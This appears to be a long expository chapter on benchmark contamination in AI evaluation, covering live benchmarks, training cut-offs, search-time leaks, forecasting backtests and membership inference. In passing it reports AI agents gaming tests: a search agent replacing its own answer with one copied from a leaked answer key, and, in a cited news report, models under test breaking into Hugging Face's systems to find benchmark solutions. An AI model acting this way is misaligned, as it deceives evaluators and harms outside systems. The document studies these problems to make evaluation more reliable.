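Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built a standing benchmark on this idea, *LiveCodeBench*. They collected contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, left out the hardest problems, and recorded each contest's date. By May 2024 they had 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023. Readers can compare the models on problems from any period they choose.

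The plots showed a steep drop for models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in September 2023. A base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May and about 0% of those from September. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its stated cut-off.

Harder problems are an unlikely explanation, because accuracy on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady over the same months. GPT-4 Turbo, whose April 2023 cut-off came before every problem in the set, also showed no drastic change.

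The size of the drop is less certain. LeetCode supplied 235 problems in 13 months, or about 18 a month, so a single month's score can be far off by chance. On problems from all three sites since September, the DeepSeek base model solved about 16%, which suggests that its score fell less than the 0% indicates.

### The live benchmarks in 2026

Live benchmarks need a steady supply of new items, and several makers have struggled to provide one. LiveCodeBench's sixth release has 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025, so none of them are new to a model with a later training cut-off. As models improve, contest problems also become less useful for detecting score drops after the cut-off, because earlier exposure adds little to a score that is already high.

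Several of the researchers behind the Codeforces study also worked on LiveBench, which covers mathematics, reasoning, data analysis, language, coding and instruction following. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* page, the whole question set changes every six months, and the makers delay publishing the newest questions. LiveBench therefore combines a recency window with a private test set. The title of the 2024 preprint described the benchmark as "contamination-free", but the title of the published version uses the more accurate "contamination-limited".

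In mathematics, MathArena tests models on competitions soon after they take place. LiveMathematicianBench turns theorems from new research papers into monthly batches of multiple-choice questions. Its site listed an update in March 2026.

The software benchmark SWE-bench-Live began in May 2025 with 1,319 tasks and grew to 1,565 a month later. Its makers planned monthly updates, but in March 2026 the newest update listed on its site was still from June 2025.

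SWE-rebench has kept going for longer. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the work, starting with about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub, each linked to a reported problem. They kept those that resolved a single problem, added or changed tests, and touched no more than 15 files, which left about 153,400.

A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. These instructions worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The program ran the new tests before and after the human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and all of them passed after it. This produced 21,336 tasks, most of them meant for training. The first version of the benchmark used 294 tasks.

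The benchmark had 860 tasks by June 2026, according to Andriushchenko (2026), one of its makers. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes an update with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026, and says larger batches are replacing small monthly ones.

The SWE-rebench leaderboard flags any result that includes problems reported before the model's release. A model's training data usually ends months before its release, so this rule leaves a safety margin. The team runs every model itself five times, using the same simple agent program.

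Automation lowers task quality. The makers trained a model to judge whether each problem description was clear enough. It agreed with human labels 79% of the time, while always choosing the more common label would have agreed 80% of the time on the same sample. The makers warn that not every task is solvable and that scores may look lower than on the hand-checked SWE-bench Verified. A lower score on the fresh tasks is therefore weak evidence that the older score was inflated.

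### LiveBrowseComp

Tests of agents that search the web have a further problem. Even when a question is absent from the training data, the model may be able to answer it without searching because it learned the relevant facts in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this problem with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to require long, persistent browsing.

The researchers first gave BrowseComp as a closed-book test, without search or other tools. One model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Its average for a single attempt must be lower, and could be as low as 14% if every question were equally hard.

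They then gave six models a fixed library of documents to search, after removing every document that supported the right answer. The models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% in the closed-book test. More than half of their search queries started from names or facts in their own reasoning rather than in the search results. The researchers conclude that agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web to confirm it.

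The comparison with the closed-book test is not entirely fair, because the instructions differed. Models in the closed-book test were instructed to make their best guess when uncertain, while most models in the search test were instructed to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent given the second instruction is following it when it finds no support and declines to guess.

#### How the questions were made

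To test search without help from memory, the researchers built 335 new questions on facts from the preceding 90 days. They drew candidate events from six databases, which cover world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Three filters followed:

1. **Recency.** They dropped any event whose main facts someone could have established from information more than 90 days old.
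2. **Obscurity.** They dropped widely known events, because developers can add those to a model within days through post-training. For films, they favoured titles with few votes and no box-office revenue. For news, they had a language model score each article's audience, fame and impact, then removed both the global headlines and the junk. About 1,000 of 459,000 articles remained.
3. **Stable answers.** They dropped facts that could still change, such as league standings or a film's total revenue.

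Trained annotators then wrote multi-step questions, each with at least one clue from the 90-day period. The answer was not allowed to appear in the first three pages of search results for the question. Other people checked the evidence and looked for alternative answers, using candidates from four language models. They also searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded the question if they could replace them all. Finally, three people tried each question, and the researchers removed it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

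New questions might just be harder, so a separate group of people attempted questions from both benchmarks, using only web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took similar amounts of time on both sets.

#### What the models scored

In the closed-book test, every model scored below 2% on LiveBrowseComp. This helps check the recency window because it shows that the models did not know the answers, whatever their true cut-offs were. With search, the models scored as follows. The last three columns use the average of four attempts, and the closed-book column uses the best of four.

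| Model | BrowseComp, closed-book | BrowseComp, with search | LiveBrowseComp, with search | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 points |
| Seed 2.0 | – | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | – | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 points |
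| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 points |
| GLM-5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 points |

The paper's summary gives the drops as 25 to 40 points, but in its results they range from 13.8 to 35.8. The order of the models also changed. DeepSeek V3.2 came last of the eleven on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The top four are too close to rank with 335 questions.

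The researchers say scores dropped because the models could no longer rely on memory, but something else probably contributed. If memory were the only cause, models that could recall more of the old answers should have dropped further. MiniMax M2.5 answered more than twice as many closed-book questions as Kimi K2.5, yet its score dropped only 2.3 points more.

Recent, obscure pages may be harder for these agents to find or read than for people. All the agents used the same search service, which the researchers list as a limitation. The human check makes it unlikely that the new questions are much harder in general, but they could still be harder for software.

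### What a cut-off date refers to

A single cut-off date describes training data only crudely, because developers gather the data from many sources over several years. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the reported cut-off from a source's effective cut-off, which is the date of the version that best matches what the model learned.

Researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low when the model gives the text a high probability. They defined a model's effective cut-off as the month with the lowest perplexity.

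The two dates agreed for models trained on the Pile, an older collection, but were years apart for the RedPajama models. The RedPajama training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the effective cut-off was in 2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023, because new web crawls contain many old copies of pages and the usual filters fail to remove near-duplicates.

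Pęzik and colleagues looked for models' knowledge cut-offs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They ordered each model's answers by event date and used a standard statistical method to find sudden drops in accuracy.

| Model | Developer's stated cut-off | Falls in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
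| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Several models had two falls, which may correspond to different stages of training. Asking a model for its cut-off date was the least reliable method. Grok-4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

Most of these mismatches are harmless if a recency window starts at the stated date, because the model had less information about recent events than that date implied. But they make it unsafe to start the window at the effective cut-off. GPT-OSS-120B may have trained on a programming problem from early 2024 even though its coverage of the news fades after September 2023. A window has to start after the last training data of any kind, but Pęzik and colleagues estimate only the earliest date at which training might have ended.

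Their method can also miss some of what a model knows, because developers train some models to decline questions about events after a declared date. Grok-4 declined 6.5% of questions about events before its declared date and 77% of questions about events after it.

Training on data from after a model's stated cut-off can make these tests unreliable. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of such data, and Roberts and colleagues suspect the same of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Post-training is a likely source because it comes last. Some developers also state the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable, but its training data can extend past that date.

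A developer may update a model without changing its name. Testers can guard against this by requesting a dated version, as Roberts and colleagues did, and recording when they ran the test. If no fixed version is available, the safest items are those that first appear after the test date has been set, such as problems from an upcoming contest.

### New items with old content

A new question can have old content. One example is the first problem on the February 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that developers often use as a benchmark. The problem was to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97.

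In base b, those numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos pointed out that someone had already asked on Quora which values of b make b + 7 divide 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. The only bases that work are 21 and 49, which sum to 70.

Papailiopoulos found close matches for other problems in the same exam. The exam has only 15 problems, so each one that a model recalls instead of solving is worth almost 7 points. Testers can search the web for older equivalents before they count an item as new, as the makers of private tests do.

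Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, make this objection to live benchmarks in general. Instead of using newly posted questions, they propose writing questions about facts that changed after the cut-off. Their program takes these facts from Wikidata, a public database that records when each fact began and ended.

For example, Lionel Messi's entry shows a move from the football club Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The program finds a Wikipedia article edited after the move and writes a question about Messi's current team. In the multiple-choice version, one of the wrong options is his old team, which can expose a model that relies on outdated memory. The program also rejects changes that return to an earlier value, such as a player rejoining a former club. People who checked samples found about 97% of the answers correct.

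Updates cost little because they need no human labour. The resulting test can still be contaminated, although Wu and colleagues call it "strictly contamination-free". News of a transfer or an appointment often comes out months before it takes effect, so a fact can begin after the cut-off and still be in the training data. The method also suits only questions about changing facts, because a new theorem or program fault has no old value in a database to compare with.

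### Telling a drop from chance

Suppose a model solves 60% of 120 items from before its cut-off and 50% of 120 items from after it. The standard error of a score p on n items is

SE = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

For 60% and 120 items, that is √(0.24 / 120), or about 4.5 points. The second score has its own error of about 4.6 points, and the error of the difference combines the two:

√(4.5² + 4.6²) ≈ 6.4 points

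Here, a difference has to be at least 12.5 points, about twice its standard error, to be distinguishable from chance. If the model were equally good at both sets, a gap of 10 points or more in either direction would still appear about one time in nine.

A measured drop can be about as small as its margin of error. Jain and colleagues report that the model Codestral solved 36.5% of problems released up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones, a drop of 8.2 points. If those figures cover all three contest sites and the problems were spread evenly over the months, they are based on about 350 and 160 problems, and the margin of error on the drop is up to 8.6 points.

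Running the model several times on the same tasks does not remove the error that comes from the choice of tasks. The five runs on SWE-rebench show how much the score varies between attempts, but a batch that happens to contain hard tasks is hard in all five. With 110 tasks and 60% accuracy, the standard error from that choice is still up to 4.7 points.

More test items make a drop in accuracy easier to detect. With about 190 items in each window, an observed drop from 60% to 50% would be just large enough to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size, a tester needs about 385 items in each window.

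#### Matching the difficulty

More items would not help if the later ones were harder. Suppose the model solves 90% of easy problems, 60% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones, whatever their date. The first window has 40 of each, and the second has 20 easy, 40 medium and 60 hard problems:

- First window: (36 + 24 + 12) / 120 = 60%
- Second window: (18 + 24 + 18) / 120 = 50%

The score drops by 10 points without any contamination. Evaluators can correct for this by calculating accuracy separately for each level of difficulty, then averaging the levels with the same weights in both windows. With equal weights, both windows give 60%, and the drop disappears. A 10-point drop that remained after this correction would be better evidence of contamination, though with 120 items in each window the margin of error would still be almost 11 points.

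The difficulty ratings must not depend on the model under test. Contest sites usually base them on how human contestants performed. This is a good independent source, but the ratings can drift as the contestants change, especially if some of them use AI.

The tester can also check the result against a second model whose training cut-off comes before both windows. Contamination cannot explain any change in that model's score, so its drop estimates how much harder the later items are. The tester can subtract that drop from the first model's drop. GPT-4 Turbo served this purpose in the LiveCodeBench results. The correction works best when the two models are similarly capable, since harder problems may affect a weak model more than a strong one.

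### Different windows and expiry

Models with different cut-offs have different windows, and scores from different windows aren't directly comparable. Suppose one model's data ends in January and another's in August, and a tester compares them at the end of November, leaving a one-month margin after each cut-off. The first model has nine months of clean items and the second has two, so only October and November are clean for both.

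At SWE-rebench's recent pace of about 44 tasks a month, the shared two-month window contains 88 tasks, and a 60% score has a standard error of 5.2 points. Scoring the older model on all nine months would give a more precise figure for it, but that figure shouldn't go into the same ranking.

Recency windows also expire, because models trained on later web crawls need newer test questions. The LiveBrowseComp questions rely on facts from early 2026, so a model trained on data from later that year could have learned all of them. Roberts and colleagues predicted in 2023 that benchmarks would become outdated faster and faster for this reason. Replacing hand-made questions is expensive, and the LiveBrowseComp researchers acknowledge that theirs are hard to produce in large numbers.

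Regularly replacing test items makes progress hard to track. If the best score rises from 50% on the spring items to 60% on the autumn items, the models may have improved or the items may have become easier. The test makers can distinguish these explanations by running the spring models on the autumn items, if those models are still available. They can also include some of the same unpublished items in both sets to compare them, but this brings back the problems of a private test set.

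Old items remain useful for detecting contamination. When a new model comes out, the monthly plot can compare its scores on them with its scores on the newest items. But if the model can search the web during the test, even the newest items are safe only until someone posts the answers.

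## Stopping agents from looking up the answers

Decontaminating the training data does not stop a model from finding leaked answers if it can search the web during the test. A search agent writes a query, receives a ranked list of web addresses with short extracts, opens some of the pages, and then either searches again or answers. If one of those pages contains the test question with its answer, the agent can copy the answer instead of working it out.

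*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "search-time contamination" for clues that come from the test set. A textbook page that explains a drug's side effects is therefore a legitimate source, but a flashcard copied from the test is not.

This kind of contamination is easier to observe than a leak into training data, because the agent's transcript records its queries, the pages it opened and its reasoning, which can show where an answer came from. But the score depends on when the test is run, since an agent that finds nothing in May could find a newly posted copy of the questions in June.

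### Copies on Hugging Face

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three of Perplexity's search agents on GPQA, SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (2,500 expert-written questions from more than a hundred fields). They logged every web address the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

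The three agents each retrieved a flagged page for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions, and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA questions. The check missed copies on other sites, and for HLE it looked only for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete".

The official HLE and GPQA files on Hugging Face had restricted access, but other users had uploaded open copies, and some had removed the canary string. In one transcript, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer to an HLE question, found the official answer in one of these copies, and gave that instead.

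On HLE, Sonar Deep Research scored over 20 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This second comparison is much better evidence because it uses the same questions with and without access to Hugging Face. It also revealed an effect on GPQA for Sonar Deep Research that the first comparison had missed.

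Even if the 15% drop means percentage points, it affects only 3.4% of the questions, so it lowers the overall HLE score by only about half a point. The true inflation may be larger, since an agent that cannot open Hugging Face may still find a copy elsewhere.

Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. They suspected the agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, this was an unintended software limitation rather than a safeguard, and it applies only to that site.

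### Three levels of exposure

Medical exam questions circulate far beyond Hugging Face, on flashcard sites, exam-preparation pages and forums. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, searched for leaks from all of these. They used six medical and biological benchmarks and mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent whose transcripts show every step. They distinguish three levels of exposure and detect each one differently:

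1. **Benchmark pages found.** The search results include an address associated with a benchmark, whether or not the agent opens it. A program compares each address with a list of known hosts, exam sites and dataset names.
2. **Question text found.** The agent opens a page that contains the question's wording but not its answer. A program finds the longest string of characters that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
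3. **Answer found.** The agent opens a page that gives the question together with the correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges this. Its instructions tell it to reject general medical knowledge and similar questions with different details, such as a patient of another age.

A match at the first level is weak evidence, because the list includes all of GitHub and any web address containing the word "test" or "question". The third detector is more reliable. On 160 questions the researchers labelled by hand, it found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

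| Benchmark | Questions | Benchmark page found | Answer found | Score, search off | Score, search on | Score, search on, no benchmark page found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 90.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 37.6% |
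| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 20.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, leaked by far the most. The agent found the answers to 507 of its questions, nearly a quarter. Yet Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by no more than about 4 points on any benchmark.

### Why so many found answers add so few points

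The two figures come from different benchmarks. The 4 points are for HLE-149, a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from HLE. They appear to be the difference between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those where it found no benchmark page (20.8%).

The answers the agent found can explain at most half of that difference. It found answers to only three of the 149 questions, which adds 2 points if it would otherwise have missed all three. The detector may have missed a few leaks, but chance alone could explain the rest, because only 77 questions had no benchmark page and the standard error of the lower score is therefore 4.6 points.

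On MedMCQA, the same subtraction gives an inflation of minus 3 points. Leaked answers are unlikely to have lowered the score. The agent more plausibly searched longer when a question was hard, and each extra search was another chance to find a benchmark page. Wang and colleagues assume that the groups they compare are equally difficult, but this result suggests that they are not.

The earlier formula, c(m − a), gives a better estimate of score inflation. For MedMCQA, c is 24% and m, the accuracy on questions with a found answer, is about 95%. Nobody knows a, the accuracy the agent would have had on those questions without the leak. The inflation is about 2.5 points if a was 85%, the accuracy on the other questions, and about 5 points if a was 72%, the score with search off. Both figures are far below 24 because the agent would have answered most of the questions correctly anyway.

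Google's Gemini Deep Research is an even clearer case of leaked answers adding little to a score. It visited pages with the answers to 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

Finding the answer matters much more when the agent is still unsure. On MedMCQA, the share of correct tentative answers rose from 19% just before the agent found the answer to 79% just after. The 19% is artificially low because Wang and colleagues counted steps with no tentative answer as wrong. Some agents also had trouble at first because websites listed the options in a different order.

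Wang and colleagues also estimated how each kind of exposure changed the rate at which the agent reached a correct answer. Finding the answer multiplied that rate by 2.2 to 8.9, depending on the benchmark. After finding only a benchmark page, the agent reached correct answers more slowly on five of the six benchmarks. Matching web addresses, as Han and colleagues did, can therefore show that an agent came near a leak but not that it benefited.

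### Why turning search off is the wrong comparison

With search off, the agent's MedMCQA score fell by 15 points. That figure overstates the inflation because the agent also lost the textbooks, guidelines and research papers that it was supposed to use. A useful comparison needs a third run, with search on but the leaking pages blocked:

S(on) − S(off) = [S(on) − S(blocked)] + [S(blocked) − S(off)]

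The first bracket is the contribution of the blocked pages, and the second is that of all other searching. Han and colleagues did all three runs and found that search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE, and that blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain.

The first bracket equals the inflation only if the block removes every leak and nothing else. A score with search off may still be contaminated, because the model may have learned the answers in training, as *LiveBrowseComp* showed with its closed-book test.

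### Limiting what the agent can reach

Testers can restrict the agent's sources beforehand or check its transcript afterwards. The methods give up different amounts of realism.

| Remedy | Cost in realism | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Low, unless it covers large general sites | Copies at addresses not on the list |
| Frozen document collection | Moderate, since the agent searches a small, ageing part of the web | Leaks already in the collection |
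| No network | High for research tasks, low for self-contained ones | Answers in local files or learned in training |
| Removing later commits from a repository | Very low | Copies of the fix elsewhere on the machine or online |
| Transcript review and rescoring | None during the test | Reworded answers and steps the transcript leaves out |

A blocklist takes little effort to set up and leaves most of the web available, but someone has to keep it up to date. The one Wang and colleagues used for detection has dozens of entries, including a research paper that printed some of the MedXpertQA questions. A longer list also removes more legitimate sources. Blocking GitHub, for instance, hides the documentation of many programs along with the benchmark files. Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters with a later check, and they asked for some of the open HLE copies to be removed or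 restricted.

With a frozen collection, the tester saves a set of documents and gives every agent the same program to search it. The tester can remove test items from the collection before the first run, and other researchers can repeat the test years later. But an agent cannot get credit for finding a good source that nobody saved, and it may encounter fewer of the misleading pages that make real research difficult.

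Choosing reputable documents isn't enough to keep answers out. Valyu, a commercial agent that searches curated sources, opened no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions. But on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which come from abstracts in the medical database PubMed, Wang and colleagues report leaks for 65 in one part of their paper and 78 in another. PubMedQA normally supplies the abstract with the question, so an agent that finds it has not necessarily cheated. The leak matters if the score is meant to show that the agent can reach the conclusion without the abstract.

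Cutting off an agent's network access works well for mathematics or programming problems that contain everything needed to solve them, but it prevents a research task from testing the agent's ability to find information online. Evaluators still have to store the answers securely, because a private answer key can be exposed if its host is breached. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of a benchmark's solutions.

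#### Later commits in code repositories

An agent can sometimes look up an answer without network access. A code repository stores its history as a series of snapshots, called commits. To prepare a repair task like those in SWE-bench, the tester downloads the repository and returns the files to the commit just before the human fix. The later commits may still be in the stored history, where an agent can find the fix.

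The tester can delete every commit, branch and label that came after the starting point, along with the leftover data that the version-control program keeps for recovery. The test stays almost as realistic, because a programmer working at that point could not have seen the later changes either. Copying only the files into a new repository is simpler, but it also erases the earlier history, which programmers often read to learn why code looks as it does.

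Neither method helps if the test machine has a newer version of the same software that already includes the fix. To check for this, a tester can search the finished environment for a few distinctive lines of the fix before the agent starts.

### Reviewing transcripts and rescoring

Transcript review leaves the agent free to search as it would in ordinary use. The simplest method is to search the transcript for text that matches the answers. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that writes simulated worlds as code and has a component that researches the task online. Its developers compared everything this component retrieved with the reference solutions and found no shared run of ten tokens. This rules out long word-for-word copies but not lightly edited ones.

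A language model can catch looser matches for roughly three cents a question. Wang and colleagues spent $221 on the judging model for about 6,800 questions. Getting access to what an agent read is a bigger obstacle than cost, because commercial agents often show only a summary and the addresses of the pages they visited. The researchers had to match those pages to the questions and check them by hand.

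After finding a leak, the tester has to decide how to score the affected questions, and that choice can change the result more than the leak did. On MedMCQA, Tongyi Deep Research scored 87.3%. Marking all 507 questions whose answers the agent found as wrong would lower that to about 64%, which is too harsh because the agent would have answered many of them unaided. Dropping those questions would give about 85%, but the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set. The fairest rule is to rerun the 507 questions with the leaking pages blocked, score the new answers, and check for leaks again in case the agent finds another copy.

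Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders repeat the review. But as Han and colleagues warn, shared logs can put the test questions and answers back on the web. A benchmark maker who wants to reuse the questions can instead give auditors private access to the transcripts.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Dates matter most when the test is to predict an event, because no page contains the answer until the event happens, and then many do. Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often run a backtest instead. They take a question whose outcome is known, choose a date before the outcome, and limit the search engine to pages from before that date. The model's training data must also end before the outcome.

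Forecasters usually get a Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether date limits keep later information out of search results. For each of 393 settled questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, they fetched about 100 pages using Google's date filter, set to return only pages from before the question opened. A language model judged that one in three of these pages contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue to the outcome, and for 41% at least one page directly revealed it. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

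The filter failed in several ways:

- **Edited pages.** For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017. Its owners had since added launches up to 2023.
- **Later articles in the margin.** An article from 2016 contained nothing about the future, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update also mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
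- **Telling absences.** For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025. It listed no such war.

The order of search results can also leak information about later events, even if every page is old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020. One result explained how the Electoral College works, a topic that became relevant to that date only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Saving old pages therefore does not fully solve the problem if a current search engine ranks them.

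The choice of questions can also leak outcomes, and no search filter can prevent this. Suppose researchers write backtest questions from news reports about 2025. If a company shut down in 2024, few reports will mention its 2025 results, so few questions will be about it. A forecaster who knows how the researchers chose the questions can guess that any company in the test survived 2024.

Leaks can make a poor forecaster look excellent. El Lahib and colleagues tested the model gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions from 2025, giving it different sets of pages to read. With pages free of later information, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages at all. With only the pages that contained strong clues or the answer, its score fell to 0.108. A real backtest would probably show a smaller effect, because the researchers chose questions with at least one page that revealed the answer and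 removed the dozens of clean pages that would normally appear alongside it.

### Recording the evidence in advance

A backtest can avoid these leaks if someone saves the search results while the outcome is still unknown. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did this in *ForecastGym* for 150 questions from two prediction markets, where people bet on events. Starting in September 2026, they queried four search services every two days and stored the results. Once the outcomes were known, they gave models the stored results in order and scored the forecasts.

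They also repeated some of the searches after 60 of the questions had been settled. With date filters on, the new results nearly revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. The same judging method flagged 10% of questions in the stored results, mostly because the outcome was already clear at the time or the judge was mistaken. The worst service, Exa, removed every result it had dated too late but let through undated ones, which made up 61% of its results.

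Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 on those questions with the stored evidence and 0.080 with Exa's filtered results. The markets' prices scored 0.176 on the full set. A researcher who relied on the date filter might have concluded that the model was much better than the market, although it did worse with the stored evidence.

Stored evidence contains only what someone thought to search for. For the forecasts that trailed the market by the most, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the evidence as to misreading. In one case, every service returned forecasts of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album that sold 61,000, while market odds implied that sales were almost certain to pass 50,000.

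The agents also cannot send their own queries, so the test measures how well a model reads evidence rather than how well it searches. Leaving out search matters because changing the search service moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models. The stored questions expire, as recency windows do, so Tao and colleagues rank only models released before a batch of questions opened.

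### Questions about the real future

The surest protection is to ask about events that have not happened yet. The agent can then search the live web freely, because no edited page, later article or new ranking can reveal the outcome. The tester has to stop accepting forecasts before the outcome becomes known. An agent can still copy someone else's forecast, such as a betting market's price, which is why Tao and colleagues hid those prices from their models.

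Metaculus runs such a test, FutureEval, in which AI forecasting programs ("bots") and professional human forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

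Looking up outcomes cannot explain the bots' improvement, although it could in a backtest. A change in question difficulty is also an unlikely explanation, because each season's score compares people and bots on the same events.

Testing bots on future events is slow. In the spring season, according to Metaculus, bots made forecasts on 297 scored questions from 7 January to 15 April 2026, and the last events were settled in May. The full analysis, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), came out on 2 September, almost eight months after the season began. The summer results followed on 1 December. A developer who wants to know whether last week's change improved a bot cannot wait that long, and by the time the results appear, newer models may have replaced those tested.

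Metaculus also runs two-week contests for faster feedback, with about 60 questions each, compared with 300 to 500 in a full season. Having fewer questions makes the random error in a score two to three times as large, and the short schedule limits the contests to events that are settled within days.

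## Probing a finished model for signs of contamination

People who cannot see a model's training data can still examine the finished model. It may give unusually high probabilities to a text from its training data, or be able to recite it. Membership inference is the use of such signs to judge whether a given text was in the training data.

The available methods depend on the tester's access to the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute the probability it assigns to each token of a test item. Many commercial models return only written answers, so the tester has to prompt the model to reproduce the item and compare the reply with the original.

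### Looking for surprising words

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Min-K% Prob, which uses token probabilities. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The tester computes the probability of each token from the tokens before it, picks the k% with the lowest probabilities, and averages their logarithms:

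Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the E selected tokens. Shi and colleagues set k to 20, so the score for a ten-token sentence uses its two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 1% and 4%, the score is (−4.6 − 3.2)/2 = −3.9. If they are 10% and 20%, it is −2.0, which is stronger evidence that the model has seen the sentence. The tester still needs to set a threshold using texts already known to be in or out of the training data.

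Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% Prob on Wikipedia articles about events. They counted 394 articles from before 2017 as seen and 394 from after the start of 2023 as unseen. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for measuring perplexity on the whole text.

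This result is weak evidence that the method detects training, because the seen and unseen articles come from different years. A program could sort many of them without a language model by looking for the names of recent politicians or products. Later papers, such as *Gap-K%* (2026), still use this collection as one of their tests.

A simple safeguard is to check whether a classifier that reads only the texts can tell the seen ones from the unseen ones. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, required this check in their own audits. In one experiment they took seen and unseen texts from different collections, and all six comparisons failed the check.

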